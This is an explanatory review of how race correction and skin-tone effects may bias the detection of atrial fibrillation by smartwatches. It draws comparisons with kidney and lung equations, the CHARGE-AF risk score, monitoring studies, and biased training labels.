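# Race correction and skin-tone bias in atrial fibrillation detection by wearable devices

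## Atrial fibrillation, wearable detection and race correction

Atrial fibrillation (AF) is an irregular heart rhythm, often without symptoms, that raises the risk of stroke. Smartwatches and fitness bands can check for it, mostly by shining light into the wrist and timing the pulse. Melanin absorbs some of that light, which has led researchers to ask whether the devices miss more AF in people with dark skin. Doctors have also long used formulas that give a different result for a Black patient than for a white one, a practice called race correction. The history of those formulas raises concerns about any proposal to adjust a wearable device, or the reading of its alerts, for race or skin tone.

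### Why atrial fibrillation matters and why doctors miss it

In a healthy heartbeat, the two upper chambers, the atria, contract just before the lower ones. In atrial fibrillation (AF), the atria lose that coordination, so blood moves sluggishly through them and can clot. A clot that reaches the brain causes a stroke. Papalamprakopoulou, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-enabled atrial fibrillation detection using smartwatches*, report that AF raises stroke risk fivefold. Barrera, Solorzano and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Smartwatches in the Detection of Atrial Fibrillation*, cite a figure of 52.5 million people with AF worldwide in 2021. Stump, Brügger and Badertscher (2026), in *Do We Still Need Conventional Holter ECGs*, give the lifetime risk as above 30%.

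Many people with AF do not know they have it, because it often comes in episodes and many episodes cause no palpitations or breathlessness. A standard electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity and the reference test for AF, lasts about ten seconds, so it detects intermittent AF only if an episode occurs during the recording. Sometimes a stroke is the first sign. Among patients whose stroke has no evident cause, prolonged monitoring finds AF in 12–14%, according to Stump and colleagues.

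Longer monitoring detects more AF. *Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch* (2026) reports the results of the Dutch EQUAL trial, which randomised 437 people aged 65 or over with a raised risk of stroke to six months with an Apple Watch or to standard care. The trial found new AF in 9.6% of the watch group and 2.3% of the standard-care group. The watch group wore the device for at least 12 hours a day, according to the American College of Cardiology's *EQUAL* (2026). Wear time matters because sensitivity depends largely on it and on how long the episodes last, as Uhe (2026) reports from a trial in stroke patients in *Smart Watches Detect Atrial Fibrillation After Stroke, Sensitivity Depends Episode Duration*.

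Detecting AF matters because it can lead to treatment. Anticoagulants, drugs that slow clotting, prevent AF-related strokes but increase bleeding. It is less clear whether they help people whose AF was detected only by a device. Barrera and colleagues contrast evidence that treating such silent AF lowers stroke rates and raises bleeding with the LOOP trial, in which implanted heart monitors found more AF without a statistically significant fall in strokes. As of October 2026, Stump and colleagues knew of no published trial that had tested whether smartwatch screening prevents strokes. A device that misses more AF in one group therefore denies that group a benefit of unknown size. The benefit is probably substantial for long episodes in older people at high risk, but may be close to zero for a few minutes of AF in a healthy forty-year-old.

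### From light to diagnosis

Watch-based detection of AF has four steps. First, in photoplethysmography (PPG), an optical sensor on the back of the watch shines light, usually green, into the skin and measures how much is reflected, which varies as blood fills and leaves the small vessels with each heartbeat. An algorithm then finds the pulse peaks and records the intervals between them in a tachogram, which it uses to determine whether the rhythm is irregular. If the irregularity persists, the watch alerts the wearer. Finally, an ECG confirms or rules out AF. European and American guidelines require an ECG for diagnosis, either the standard 12-lead recording or a shorter strip that a physician has reviewed, and Stump and colleagues warn against starting anticoagulants based on an alert alone.

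Many watches can also record an ECG. The wearer opens an app, touches the watch with a finger of the other hand and holds still for about 30 seconds, and software labels the recording as normal rhythm, AF or inconclusive. Reports of smartwatch accuracy often combine this function with PPG, although the two have different weaknesses. PPG runs in the background and can detect an episode the wearer does not feel, but it depends on light passing through the skin. The ECG measures a voltage between the two arms, so melanin has no obvious way to interfere with it. However, the wearer has to start the recording, and a person without symptoms has little reason to do so before receiving an alert. If a fault in the optical sensor prevents that alert, the wearer may never record an ECG, even though skin tone should not affect that test.

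### Four measures of accuracy

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people wear a watch and 100 of them have AF.

| | Have AF | Do not have AF | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| No alert | 20 | 9,780 | 9,800 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Suppose a device screens 10,000 people, 100 of whom have AF, and alerts 200 people, 80 of whom have AF. Sensitivity is the share of people or recordings with AF that the device flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share without AF that it does not flag, here 9,780 of 9,900, or 98.8%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that turn out to be AF, here 80 of 200, or 40%. Diagnostic yield is the number of confirmed cases divided by everyone alerted, including people who had no further test. If only 50 of the 200 alerted people have an ECG, and it confirms AF in 20 of them, the yield is 20 of 200,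 or 10%.

PPV depends on how common AF is. When the same watch is used by cardiology patients, half of whom have AF, its PPV rises from 40% to more than 98%. Two racial groups with different rates of AF will therefore have different PPVs even if the watch performs identically in both. Yield has a further weakness, because it falls whenever people skip the follow-up test for any reason.

The Apple Heart Study, which enrolled about 419,000 Apple Watch users, shows how much these figures can vary. In the counts tabulated by Barrera and colleagues, 2,161 people received an alert and an ECG patch confirmed AF in 153 of them, a yield of 7%. Among those who returned a patch, 34% had AF. When an alert came while the patch was recording, the patch showed AF 84% of the time, which is the PPV that Papalamprakopoulou and colleagues report. All three figures are correct, but the 34% is low partly because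 AF comes and goes, and a patch worn for a week after the alert can easily miss it.

### The headline figure

The meta-analysis by Barrera and colleagues pooled 26 studies with more than 17,000 patients and found that smartwatches had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 97%, though the same article also gives figures of 96.1% and 96.4%. PPG and ECG watches did about equally well. Two other meta-analyses from 2025 covered only the on-demand ECG. Shahid, Iqbal and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Apple Watch Electrocardiogram for Atrial Fibrillation*, pooled 11 studies and found 95% for both measures. Iqhrammullah, Abdullah and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and interpretability of smartwatch electrocardiogram for early detection of atrial fibrillation*, found 86% sensitivity and 94% specificity when software read the tracing, and 96% and 95% when trained staff read it.

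These are good numbers, but there are several reasons to treat them as upper limits. Most of the patients were not ordinary watch wearers. In the pool of Barrera and colleagues, 11% had AF, as did 47% in that of Shahid and colleagues, many of them in hospital for procedures to treat it. Results also varied widely between studies, almost entirely for reasons other than chance, and a test for publication bias was only just positive. One 2018 study of Apple Watch users supplied 9,750 patients, more than half of the larger pool, but Shahid and colleagues include only 51 participants from it.

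In a Swiss comparison of five devices, software could not classify 17 to 26% of the ECGs. Papalamprakopoulou and colleagues report 85% sensitivity and 75% specificity for the Apple Watch in that comparison, while Shahid and colleagues report 93% and 96%. Most likely, the lower figures count inconclusive tracings as failures and the higher figures leave them out. If one group of wearers gets more unreadable signals than another, excluding those signals will hide the difference.

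Barrera and colleagues collected each study's setting, sample size, device and participants' ages, but they give no accuracy figure by race or skin tone, which is the main limitation for questions of race and skin. None of the 26 studies took place in sub-Saharan Africa. The pooled 95% could mean that the devices perform equally well for everyone, or that they perform much worse in a group that made up a few per cent of participants.

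### Race correction in kidney and lung medicine

A race correction is a term or rule in a clinical calculation that changes the result according to the patient's recorded race. Estimates of kidney function are the plainest example. Kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product of muscle, from the blood, and laboratories use its level in the blood to estimate how much fluid the kidneys filter per minute. Two standard American formulas, MDRD and the 2009 CKD-EPI equation, multiplied that estimate by about 1.21 and 1.16 respectively if the patient was Black. *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* explains that they did so because Black participants in earlier studies had higher average creatinine at the same measured kidney function. Merid and Volpe (2023), in *Race Correction and Algorithmic Bias in Atrial Fibrillation Wearable Technologies*, object that the samples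 were small and that researchers treated race itself as the cause.

For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.5 milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 equation estimates kidney function at 17.9 if he is recorded as non-Black and 20.8 if he is recorded as Black. In the United States, patients start to build up time on the transplant waiting list at 20 or below, so his recorded race could determine whether his waiting time begins.

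In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force, which recommended that every US laboratory immediately adopt the 2021 CKD-EPI equation, which has no race variable (*Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* describes the process). Only deleting the race multiplier from the old equation would have underestimated kidney function in Black adults by a wider margin, according to *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome*, so the statisticians refitted the whole formula. The new equation gives the man above 19.2 regardless of his race, a value between the two old results, and he now qualifies.

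The refit redistributed the error without removing it. According to *CYSTATIN C*, the 2021 equation on average slightly overestimates kidney function in non-Black people and underestimates it in Black people. European laboratory bodies have kept the 2009 equation but dropped its adjustment for Black patients. Equations that combine creatinine with a second blood marker, cystatin C, are more accurate and leave smaller differences between Black and non-Black patients, according to *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer*. Much of the case for race correction had rested on the limitations of using creatinine alone.

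In spirometry, a lung test, the patient blows into a tube and software compares the result with the normal value for someone of the same age, sex and height. For Black patients, the software also lowered the normal value. Merid and Volpe trace this practice to nineteenth-century claims of racial inferiority and to comparisons of Black and white asbestos workers in the 1970s. *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* reports that more recent surveys do find lung function 12–15% lower in Black people after allowing for age, sex and height. The widely used 2012 reference equations had separate norms for four ethnic groups.

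The lower norm for Black patients makes the same breath look healthier. Suppose the normal value is 3.0 litres for a white woman and 2.6 litres for a Black woman of the same age and height. If each blows 2.3 litres, the white woman is at 77% of normal and the Black woman at 88%, and under an old rule of thumb anything below 80% is abnormal. According to *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients*, race-adjusted norms may have led doctors to underrate chronic lung disease and overlook emphysema in Black patients. Low lung function is also associated with higher mortality regardless of race, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a low value is normal for some people.

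In April 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended a single set of "race-neutral" norms instead. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* describes how their makers used the same 74,187 healthy non-smokers from 33 countries as in 2012, but dropped race as a predictor and gave more weight to underrepresented groups. The new norms are an average across groups. According to *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation*, more Black patients and fewer white patients now have readings in the abnormal range. An abnormal reading can lead to earlier treatment, but it can also count against someone who needs lung surgery.

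Researchers can check a kidney formula against directly measured kidney function. No comparable test establishes what a "normal" breath is, so the lung debate is about which norm best predicts illness and death. AF detection resembles the kidney case, because an ECG recorded at the same moment can show whether an alert was right.

### Race, ancestry and skin tone

The kidney and lung formulas used the race recorded on a form. Race is a social classification, usually self-reported in studies, and it does not measure genes or skin tone. Ancestry is a person's descent, which geneticists can estimate from DNA. Skin tone is the colour of the skin, which researchers rate on a scale or measure with an instrument as a rough guide to melanin content. The three overlap loosely, and self-declared race may not match a person's genetic background. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* states that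 race cannot stand in for ancestry even where ancestry influences lung function, because air quality and other exposures also affect the lungs.

Ancestry, skin tone and race could each affect AF detection through a different mechanism. A gene variant that protects against AF would vary with ancestry, an optical fault with skin tone, and unequal access to a cardiologist with race, income and insurance. A study that sorts people by one of these three categories and draws conclusions about another can hide a real effect or suggest a false one. Suppose a sensor misses ten more AF cases in every hundred, but only in the darkest-skinned fifth of Black wearers. A comparison of Black and white participants would show a gap of two in a hundred, which most studies could not distinguish from zero. A race gap in confirmed AF can also appear with a flawless sensor if one group has less AF or gets fewer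 follow-up ECGs.

Even careful writers use race and skin tone interchangeably. Merid and Volpe argue that because PPG works poorly on darker skin, AF will go undetected in Black populations. But Papalamprakopoulou and colleagues call the evidence on skin pigmentation inconclusive, and Merid and Volpe present no measurements of AF detection by race or skin tone. They also describe the sensor's weakness as a subtle form of race correction, which stretches the term. A kidney formula with a race multiplier gives different estimates for two men with the same blood test results if their recorded races differ. An optical sensor doesn't use recorded race. If it works poorly on dark skin, it will work equally poorly on dark-skinned men from Chennai and Lagos, and better on a light-skinned Black American.

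## Race in estimates of who has atrial fibrillation

CHARGE-AF, the best-known formula for predicting AF, uses the patient's recorded race. It estimates the chance that someone without AF will develop it within five years, and gives a higher figure for a white person than for an otherwise identical Black person. Some researchers use it to choose whom to screen. Its race term reflects the fact that American doctors diagnose AF less often in Black patients than in white ones, although Black patients have more of the conditions that lead to it. The term makes the estimate more accurate if Black people truly have less AF, but understates their risk if doctors miss more of their AF. The evidence suggests that both are true, but nobody has established how much each contributes to the gap in diagnoses.

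### How the race term works

In *Simple Risk Model Predicts Incidence of Atrial Fibrillation*, Alonso, Krijthe and colleagues (2013) built the score from three long-running American studies of 18,556 people aged 46 to 94, of whom 81% were white and 19% African American. During follow-up, 1,186 developed AF. The researchers used a regression model to estimate how much each characteristic raises or lowers the rate of new AF, and kept eleven that a family doctor can find out without an ECG or a blood test: age, race, height, weight, systolic and diastolic blood pressure, smoking, blood-pressure drugs, diabetes, heart failure and a past heart attack.

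Each characteristic has a coefficient. The user multiplies each coefficient by the patient's value, adds the results to get a sum S, and enters it in this formula:

five-year risk = 1 − 0.9718412736^exp(S − 12.58156)

A patient whose S is 12.58156 has a risk of 2.8%, and each increase in S multiplies the rate of new AF. White race adds 0.465 to S, which multiplies the rate by 1.59 (95% confidence interval 1.33 to 1.91). The formula adds less for current smoking (0.359), blood-pressure drugs (0.349) or diabetes (0.237), and slightly more for a past heart attack (0.496).

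Two hypothetical people aged 70, one Black and one white, are both 175 cm tall, weigh 85 kg and have a blood pressure of 140/80 on treatment. Neither smokes or has diabetes, heart failure or a past heart attack. They can be men or women, because CHARGE-AF doesn't use sex.

| | Calculation | Black patient | White patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 70/5 × 0.5083 | 7.12 | 7.12 |
| Height | 175/10 × 0.2478 | 4.34 | 4.34 |
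| Weight | 85/15 × 0.1155 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Systolic pressure | 140/20 × 0.1972 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| Diastolic pressure | 80/10 × −0.1013 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| Blood-pressure drugs | 0.3489 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Race | 0.4649 if white | 0 | 0.46 |
| S | | 13.03 | 13.49 |
| Five-year risk | | 4.4% | 6.8% |

These coefficients come from *CHARGE-AF in a national routine primary care electronic health records database*, a Dutch test of the score, and have more decimal places than those in the original paper. The original paper's rounded coefficients give 4.3% for the Black patient. Researchers commonly treat a risk of 5% or more as high, so only the white patient counts as high risk. The race term changes the estimate by about as much as four and a half years of age. With everything else fixed, the white patient reaches 5% shortly before turning 67 and the Black patient a few months after turning 71.

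Kartoun, Khurshid and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction performance and fairness heterogeneity in cardiovascular risk models*, measured the effect in the health records of 4.75 million patients. Among those aged 75 to 84, Black patients were 23 percentage points less likely than white patients to reach the 5% threshold. Sensitivity was 17 points lower in Black patients, meaning the score flagged a smaller share of those later diagnosed with AF, and specificity was 23 points higher. The score ranked patients by risk about equally well within each race.

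A lower sensitivity at a fixed cut-off doesn't prove that the score is wrong. Any group with a lower true rate of AF will have fewer members above the 5% cut-off, including fewer of those who go on to develop AF. Removing a variable from the score doesn't guarantee equal treatment. In the same records, the score's sensitivity at ages 65 to 74 was 31 percentage points lower for women than for men, although the formula doesn't include sex. It does include height and weight, and women are on average shorter and lighter.

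### Scores that leave race out

The older Framingham score has no race variable, but its developers worked with a mostly white cohort. *Assessing the Risk of Developing Atrial Fibrillation* (Ebell, 2025) describes a newer score, HARMS2-AF, that also omits race. It gives points for hypertension (4), age (1 for 60 to 64, 2 from 65), obesity (1), male sex (2), sleep apnoea (2), smoking (1) and alcohol (1 or 2). If the 70-year-olds in the example are men without sleep apnoea who drink little, both score 8, which puts them in the moderate group, with a ten-year risk of about 6%.

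This is lower than the white patient's five-year risk under CHARGE-AF, probably because HARMS2-AF is based on data from the UK Biobank, a study of British volunteers. Kartoun and colleagues found much less AF in these volunteers than in American patients.

*Artificial Intelligence for Prediction and Detection of Atrial Fibrillation from Sinus-Rhythm Electrocardiograms* describes two more race-free scores from East Asia, C2HEST, which was developed in Chinese and Korean cohorts, and the Taiwan AF score, which was developed in records of more than 7.2 million adults. Scores like these leave race out partly because their data contained little racial variation. About 95% of the UK Biobank participants that Kartoun and colleagues analysed were white. A mostly white dataset can't show whether a score without a race term is accurate for Black patients. When British researchers compared three scores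 by ethnicity in *Prediction of short-term atrial fibrillation risk using primary care electronic health records*, their estimate of C2HEST's accuracy in Black patients was so imprecise that it ranged from no better than chance to excellent.

Users also cannot simply delete the race term from CHARGE-AF, because everyone would then get the estimate for a Black patient. The Dutch researchers had no ethnicity data, so they entered every patient as white, reasoning that about 95% of the Dutch population is white and that leaving the field blank would underestimate risk. As with the kidney formula, a fair version without race has to be refitted. Texas Heart Institute's *Dr. Matthew Segar Recognized With DEI Abstract Award From Heart Rhythm Society* describes one attempt, a machine-learning model presented at a 2024 conference. It uses age, health factors, laboratory results, insurance and education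 in place of race, and its developers found that it predicted AF better than CHARGE-AF and more evenly across races.

### The AF paradox

The race term in CHARGE-AF adjusts for an unexplained difference between Black and white participants. In the Cardiovascular Health Study, one of the model's cohorts, 62% of Black participants took blood-pressure drugs and 24% had diabetes, compared with 44% and 15% of white participants. High blood pressure and diabetes both raise the risk of AF, yet 9% of Black participants developed it, compared with 13% of white participants. Cardiologists call this combination of more risk factors and fewer diagnoses the AF paradox.

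American studies consistently find fewer AF diagnoses among Black participants than white ones. *Incidence of atrial fibrillation in whites and African Americans*, which covers another of the CHARGE-AF cohorts, reports a 41% lower risk of diagnosis in Black participants after adjusting for age and sex. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in the Management of Atrial Fibrillation* (Tamirisa, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2021) reviews a study of nearly 14,000 people in which Black participants developed AF at 0.46 times the white rate, despite having more diabetes, hypertension and obesity. Other groups also have fewer diagnoses than white people. In a British study of 417,525 people, 0.4% of South Asian and 2.4% of white participants had AF after adjusting for age.

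All these studies count only detected AF. Alonso and colleagues identified cases from ECGs at study visits, which can easily miss intermittent AF, and from hospital discharge codes. They acknowledge that they may have missed AF without symptoms, but note that earlier studies had found this way of identifying cases adequate and that AF rates by age and race agreed across the cohorts despite differences in method. This agreement makes a fault in one study less likely, but it can't rule out a fault shared by all the cohorts.

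There are signs that AF goes unrecognised in Black patients. In one study that Tamirisa and colleagues cite, Black participants with ECG-confirmed AF were about a third as likely as white ones to know they had it. Black patients in an American registry also reported worse symptoms, and Black patients with AF have more strokes and heart failure than white patients with AF. These differences would arise if doctors found only the more severe cases in Black patients, but also if Black patients received poorer treatment after diagnosis.

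Gaps in health insurance in the United States are unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Ethnic Differences in Atrial Fibrillation* (Frimodt-Møller, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that white participants had the highest risk of AF in Britain too, where health care is free to everyone. Even with free care, though, people may not seek it equally, and doctors may not look equally hard for AF.

### Diagnosed AF compared with monitored AF

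A better test is to monitor everyone in the same way, whatever their doctors have diagnosed. *Differences by Race/Ethnicity* (Heckbert and Austin, 2020) did this in the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis (MESA), which had enrolled 6,814 Americans without known cardiovascular disease in 2000 to 2002. In 2016 to 2018, 1,556 of them, with an average age of 74, wore an ECG monitor for 14 days. The researchers compared the results with the same people's AF diagnoses from the previous 14 years.

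| | White | Black | Hispanic | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of participants | 41% | 25% | 21% | 14% |
| AF diagnosed in ordinary care | 11.3% | 6.6% | 7.8% | 9.9% |
| AF found by 14-day monitor | 7.1% | 6.4% | 6.9% | 5.2% |

After adjustment for risk factors, diagnosed AF was 6.6 percentage points less common in Black than in white participants (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 10.1). AF detected by the monitor was almost equally common in the two groups. Both measurements come from the same people, so differences between samples can't easily explain the result. Heckbert and Austin take it as support for the view that doctors recognise AF less often in Black patients.

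The study is small for so important a conclusion, with about 390 Black participants, of whom about 25 had AF detected by the monitor. By a rough calculation, the 0.7-point gap has a margin of error of about three points either way, so the true Black rate could be nearly four points below the white rate or two points above it. Monitoring for 14 days also misses some intermittent AF and may miss AF in patients whose treatment has restored a normal rhythm. More white participants had been diagnosed and so could have been treated, which could have lowered the white rate and made the groups look more alike. The sample was also limited to people who had survived and stayed in the study for at least 14 years.

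A similar study by Tamirisa and colleagues points slightly the other way. In it, 2,616 people from another cohort wore a patch monitor for up to two weeks, which detected previously unrecognised AF in 3.3% of white men, 2.5% of white women, 2.1% of Black men and 1.6% of Black women. But the figures for Black participants are based on only about a dozen cases. Together, the two studies show that the racial gap in AF found by monitoring is probably smaller than the gap in diagnoses, but they can't establish that it is zero.

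Ascertainment bias is a difference that arises because people look harder for a condition in one group. Hulstaert, Boehme and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing ascertainment bias in atrial fibrillation across US minority groups*, looked for it in insurance claims from 42 million Americans. They compared AF in all adults with AF in people who had recently had a stroke, assuming that hospitals monitor stroke patients regardless of race. Among all adults, Hispanic patients had 65% less AF than white patients, and Asian patients had 46% less. Among stroke patients, the gaps were 24% and 22%.

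The gap between Black and white patients was no smaller among stroke patients than among all adults. Among all adults, 4.9% of Black patients and 5.9% of white patients had AF, a relative gap of 17%. Among stroke patients, the figures were about 24% and 32%, a relative gap of about 25%. The paper's abstract lists the stroke percentages in an order that doesn't match its own calculations, which are correct only if the 32% belongs to white patients. The data company assigned race from patients' names and addresses, so some patients are probably misclassified.

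### What implanted devices can show

Pacemakers and implanted defibrillators can record the rhythm of the heart's upper chambers continuously for years, so detection doesn't depend on AF occurring during a two-week monitoring period. The largest comparison, the American College of Cardiology's *Racial Differences in Device-Detected Incident AF* (2024), covers 88,427 patients with no previous AF, 8,045 of them Black, and counts any episode of at least six minutes. Over an average of 2.2 years, the devices recorded AF in 40% of patients. The rate was 28.0 cases per 100 person-years in white patients and 24.9 in Black patients. After adjustment for age, sex and other illnesses, the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate was 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.06).

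On the same scale, the CHARGE-AF race term corresponds to a ratio of 0.63, far outside that interval. However, the 1.02 averages opposite results in different subgroups. White patients had more AF among people with pacemakers and people over 72, while Black patients had more among people with defibrillators and people under 62. Patients receive defibrillators mainly for weak hearts or dangerous rhythms, and pacemakers mainly for slow rhythms, so neither group resembles people who buy a watch. The result shows that AF isn't always less common in Black people, but it doesn't give the right ratio for healthy adults.

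Two other large studies that Tamirisa and colleagues tabulate also followed people with implanted devices, but the researchers identified AF from billing claims. A device can record an episode that no doctor reviews or bills for, so these studies may miss AF in the same way ordinary records do. They found ratios of 0.75 in Medicare patients and 0.91 in pacemaker patients in three states. In the pacemaker study, Black patients had more atrial flutter, a related rhythm, with a ratio of 1.29. CHARGE-AF counts flutter as AF, so how a study codes flutter affects its result. A smaller study used device recordings and found AF lasting more than six minutes in 18% of white patients and 8 to 10% of Black, Chinese and Japanese patients, but only 73 participants were Black.

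The strongest evidence that Black people have less AF comes from studies of stroke patients. *Racial Differences in the Incidence of Atrial Fibrillation After Cryptogenic Stroke* covers 416 consecutive patients at one hospital who received an insertable monitor, a small recorder under the skin, after a stroke with no evident cause. Reviewers checked the recorded episodes, and AF was about half as common in Black as in white patients. *Post-stroke atrial fibrillation detection with insertable cardiac monitors in older adults* covers about 8,200 patients, and the monitors detected AF in Black patients at 0.64 times the rate in other patients. Adjusting for how often clinics read the monitors did not change that figure.

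British data also show a lower rate of AF in non-white patients. *Ethnic Contrasts in Stroke Risk Factors and the Atrial Fibrillation Paradox* reports that, after clinics introduced systematic monitoring of outpatients, 8.5% of non-white and 21.4% of white patients had AF. The non-white category combines several groups, so the result isn't specific to Black patients.

Lower AF rates in Black stroke patients are compatible with equal rates in the general population. Black Americans have more high blood pressure and diabetes, which cause strokes without any AF. If AF were equally common in both races, it would therefore account for a smaller share of strokes in Black patients, and monitors would find it less often. Restricting a study to unexplained strokes reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

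| Group studied | How researchers identified AF | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|
| CHARGE-AF cohorts (Alonso and colleagues) | Study ECGs, hospital codes | 0.63 |
| MESA, ordinary care (Heckbert and Austin) | Diagnoses over 14 years | 0.58 (unadjusted) |
| MESA, monitored (Heckbert and Austin) | 14-day ECG | 0.90 (unadjusted) |
| Medicare patients with implanted devices (Tamirisa and colleagues) | Billing claims | 0.75 (against all non-Black) |
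| Pacemaker patients, three states (Tamirisa and colleagues) | Billing claims | 0.91 |
| Pacemaker and defibrillator patients (American College of Cardiology) | Device recordings | 1.02 |
| Unexplained stroke, one hospital (*Racial differences in the incidence of atrial fibrillation after cryptogenic stroke*) | Insertable monitor | 0.49 |

### What ancestry studies can show

Researchers use genetic studies to test whether AF risk is related to ancestry and not just to recorded race. In one study that Tamirisa and colleagues review, Marcus and colleagues estimated European ancestry from DNA in two of the three CHARGE-AF cohorts. Each additional 10 percentage points of European ancestry was associated with a 13% higher risk of AF after adjustment for other risk factors.

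This is weaker evidence for an inherited contribution than it looks. The study used the same diagnoses as the race comparisons, so the slope would look similar if doctors had missed more AF in people with more African ancestry. Ancestry is also correlated with skin tone, neighbourhood and income, and adjusting for medical risk factors doesn't remove their effects. A study that monitored people for AF and also estimated their ancestry would separate these explanations better.

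Researchers have also found specific genetic variants, including one that protects against AF and is more common in Black than in white Americans, but they thought it unlikely to explain the whole paradox. Dalal, Boursiquot and Jackson (2025), in *Racial and Ethnic Differences*, likewise give genetics a modest role.

In *Atrial ectopy as a mediator*, Christensen, Nguyen and colleagues used 24-hour ECGs to count premature atrial beats, early beats from the upper chambers that often precede AF. The frequency of these beats accounted for 19.5% of the association between race and AF. An ECG recorder counts them equally in everyone, so part of the difference probably comes from the heart itself rather than from differences in diagnosis. Smaller left atria in some Black populations would also contribute. Neither finding shows whether the cause is genetic, because blood pressure, diet and other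 exposures also affect the heart.

CHARGE-AF's race term therefore predicts diagnoses well, but it probably overstates the difference in AF itself. The size of the overstatement is uncertain, since studies that don't rely on doctors' diagnoses give ratios from about 0.5 to 1.0.

### Who is offered monitoring

Estimates of AF risk can affect wearable results by determining who gets a device. *Serial 7-Day Electrocardiogram Patch Screening for AF in High-Risk Older Women* (2022) describes a study that recruited only postmenopausal women with a five-year CHARGE-AF risk of at least 5%. A Black woman therefore had to be older or sicker than a white woman to qualify. In the worked example, the white patient would have qualified for the study but the Black patient would not.

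The score may also be a poor way to choose. *Deep learning prediction of left atrial structure and function from 12-lead electrocardiograms* reports that being in the top fifth on CHARGE-AF predicted AF on the MESA monitors about six years later with an accuracy of 0.58, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The full score reached 0.765 for diagnosed AF in the data Alonso and colleagues used to build it. The comparison isn't quite fair, because splitting people into two groups loses information and the monitors found only 82 cases. Still, the gap is a reason not to assume that a score built to predict diagnosed AF will also find undiagnosed AF.

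Those studies used ECG monitors, and smartwatch trials have selected participants differently. According to NEJM Clinician, the Dutch EQUAL trial selected people by age and by CHA2DS2-VASc, a stroke risk score, with a threshold of 2 for men and 3 for women. The score counts heart failure, hypertension, age, diabetes, stroke, vascular disease and sex, but not race. Black Americans have more hypertension and diabetes, so it would tend to admit more of them. The American REGAL trial plans to give Apple Watches to up to 2,000 older adults whom an algorithm has flagged from an ECG, according to *Realtime diagnosis from electrocardiogram artificial intelligence*. People who buy a watch and turn on its alerts are not screened by a risk score.

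### What the training data count as AF

Race can also affect a model's estimates through its training data. Suppose that 10% of both Black and white patients have AF, but doctors have diagnosed 90% of the white cases and only 60% of the Black cases. The records will show AF in 9% of white patients and 6% of Black patients. A model trained on these records will estimate that AF is a third less common in Black patients, and it will appear accurate when tested against the same records.

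Removing race from a model doesn't necessarily make its estimates fairer, because insurance, education and the number of clinic visits can each partly stand in for race. The Texas Heart Institute's race-free model uses insurance and education. If its developers identified AF cases from ordinary diagnoses, the model may be fairer at predicting who gets diagnosed with AF without being fairer at predicting who has it.

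The risk depends on what the model has to learn. Developers usually train a pulse-rhythm detector on recordings labeled from a simultaneous ECG, so a diagnosis missed years earlier has no effect. An algorithm such as the one in REGAL looks for signs of AF in an ECG that may show a normal rhythm. It has to be trained on patients known to have AF at other times, and a patient whose AF nobody recorded is labeled as not having it. If that happens more often to Black patients, the algorithm will flag too few of them, and they will receive fewer watches. Heckbert and Austin's results make unequal labels plausible in American records, but they don't show that such labels affected this algorithm.

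### How a clinician reads an alert

A clinician may trust an alert less if the patient belongs to a group with less AF. Lower prevalence does reduce positive predictive value (PPV) when sensitivity and specificity stay the same. For example, if a watch has 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and 10,000 people in a group with 3% prevalence wear it, it flags 285 of the 300 people with AF and 97 of the 9,700 without it. PPV is 285 out of 382, or 75%. In a group of the same size with 1.5% prevalence, it flags about 143 of the 150 people with AF and about 99 of the 9,850 without it, and PPV falls to 59%.

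The calculated PPV depends heavily on which prevalence the clinician uses. With the diagnosed rates in MESA, 11.3% in white and 6.6% in Black participants, the same watch has a PPV of 92% and 87%, respectively. With the monitored rates, 7.1% and 6.4%, the PPVs are 88% and 87%. Using prevalence from equal monitoring therefore reduces the racial difference in PPV from about five percentage points to about one.

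Even with the larger gap, an alert should still lead to an ECG, because the alert has a 59% chance of being right and an ECG is inexpensive and safe. Patients would be harmed if a clinician took "Black patients have less AF" as a reason to skip the ECG, or treated a single normal ten-second tracing as conclusive. Each missed confirmation would leave another Black patient undiagnosed and further lower the group's recorded rate of AF. Merid and Volpe raise this concern about using race to interpret wearable data, based on the history of race correction in other fields. Researchers could measure the effect by showing clinicians identical alerts with different recorded races and comparing how often they order an ECG.

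### Race as an input, stated or inferred

A watch's software could also use race in its calculations, as the old kidney equations did. The basic method has no obvious need for it, because software can judge whether a tachogram is irregular without any information about the wearer. Merid and Volpe base their charge of race correction on the sensor and on clinicians' interpretation, not on a race field in the software, but they point out that manufacturers keep their algorithms proprietary, which makes outside audits difficult. Readers can check a particular Apple, Fitbit or Samsung product in the public summary that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes when it clears a device. A summary can show whether the software takes race as an input, but not what a trained model has learned from the signal.

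A neural network that receives the raw light signal could infer skin tone from it, and so, loosely, race, even if race is not an input. If the dark-skinned people in its training data had less AF, the network could learn to require more irregularity before it flags them. The effect would resemble a race correction based on skin tone, even though nobody had written one.

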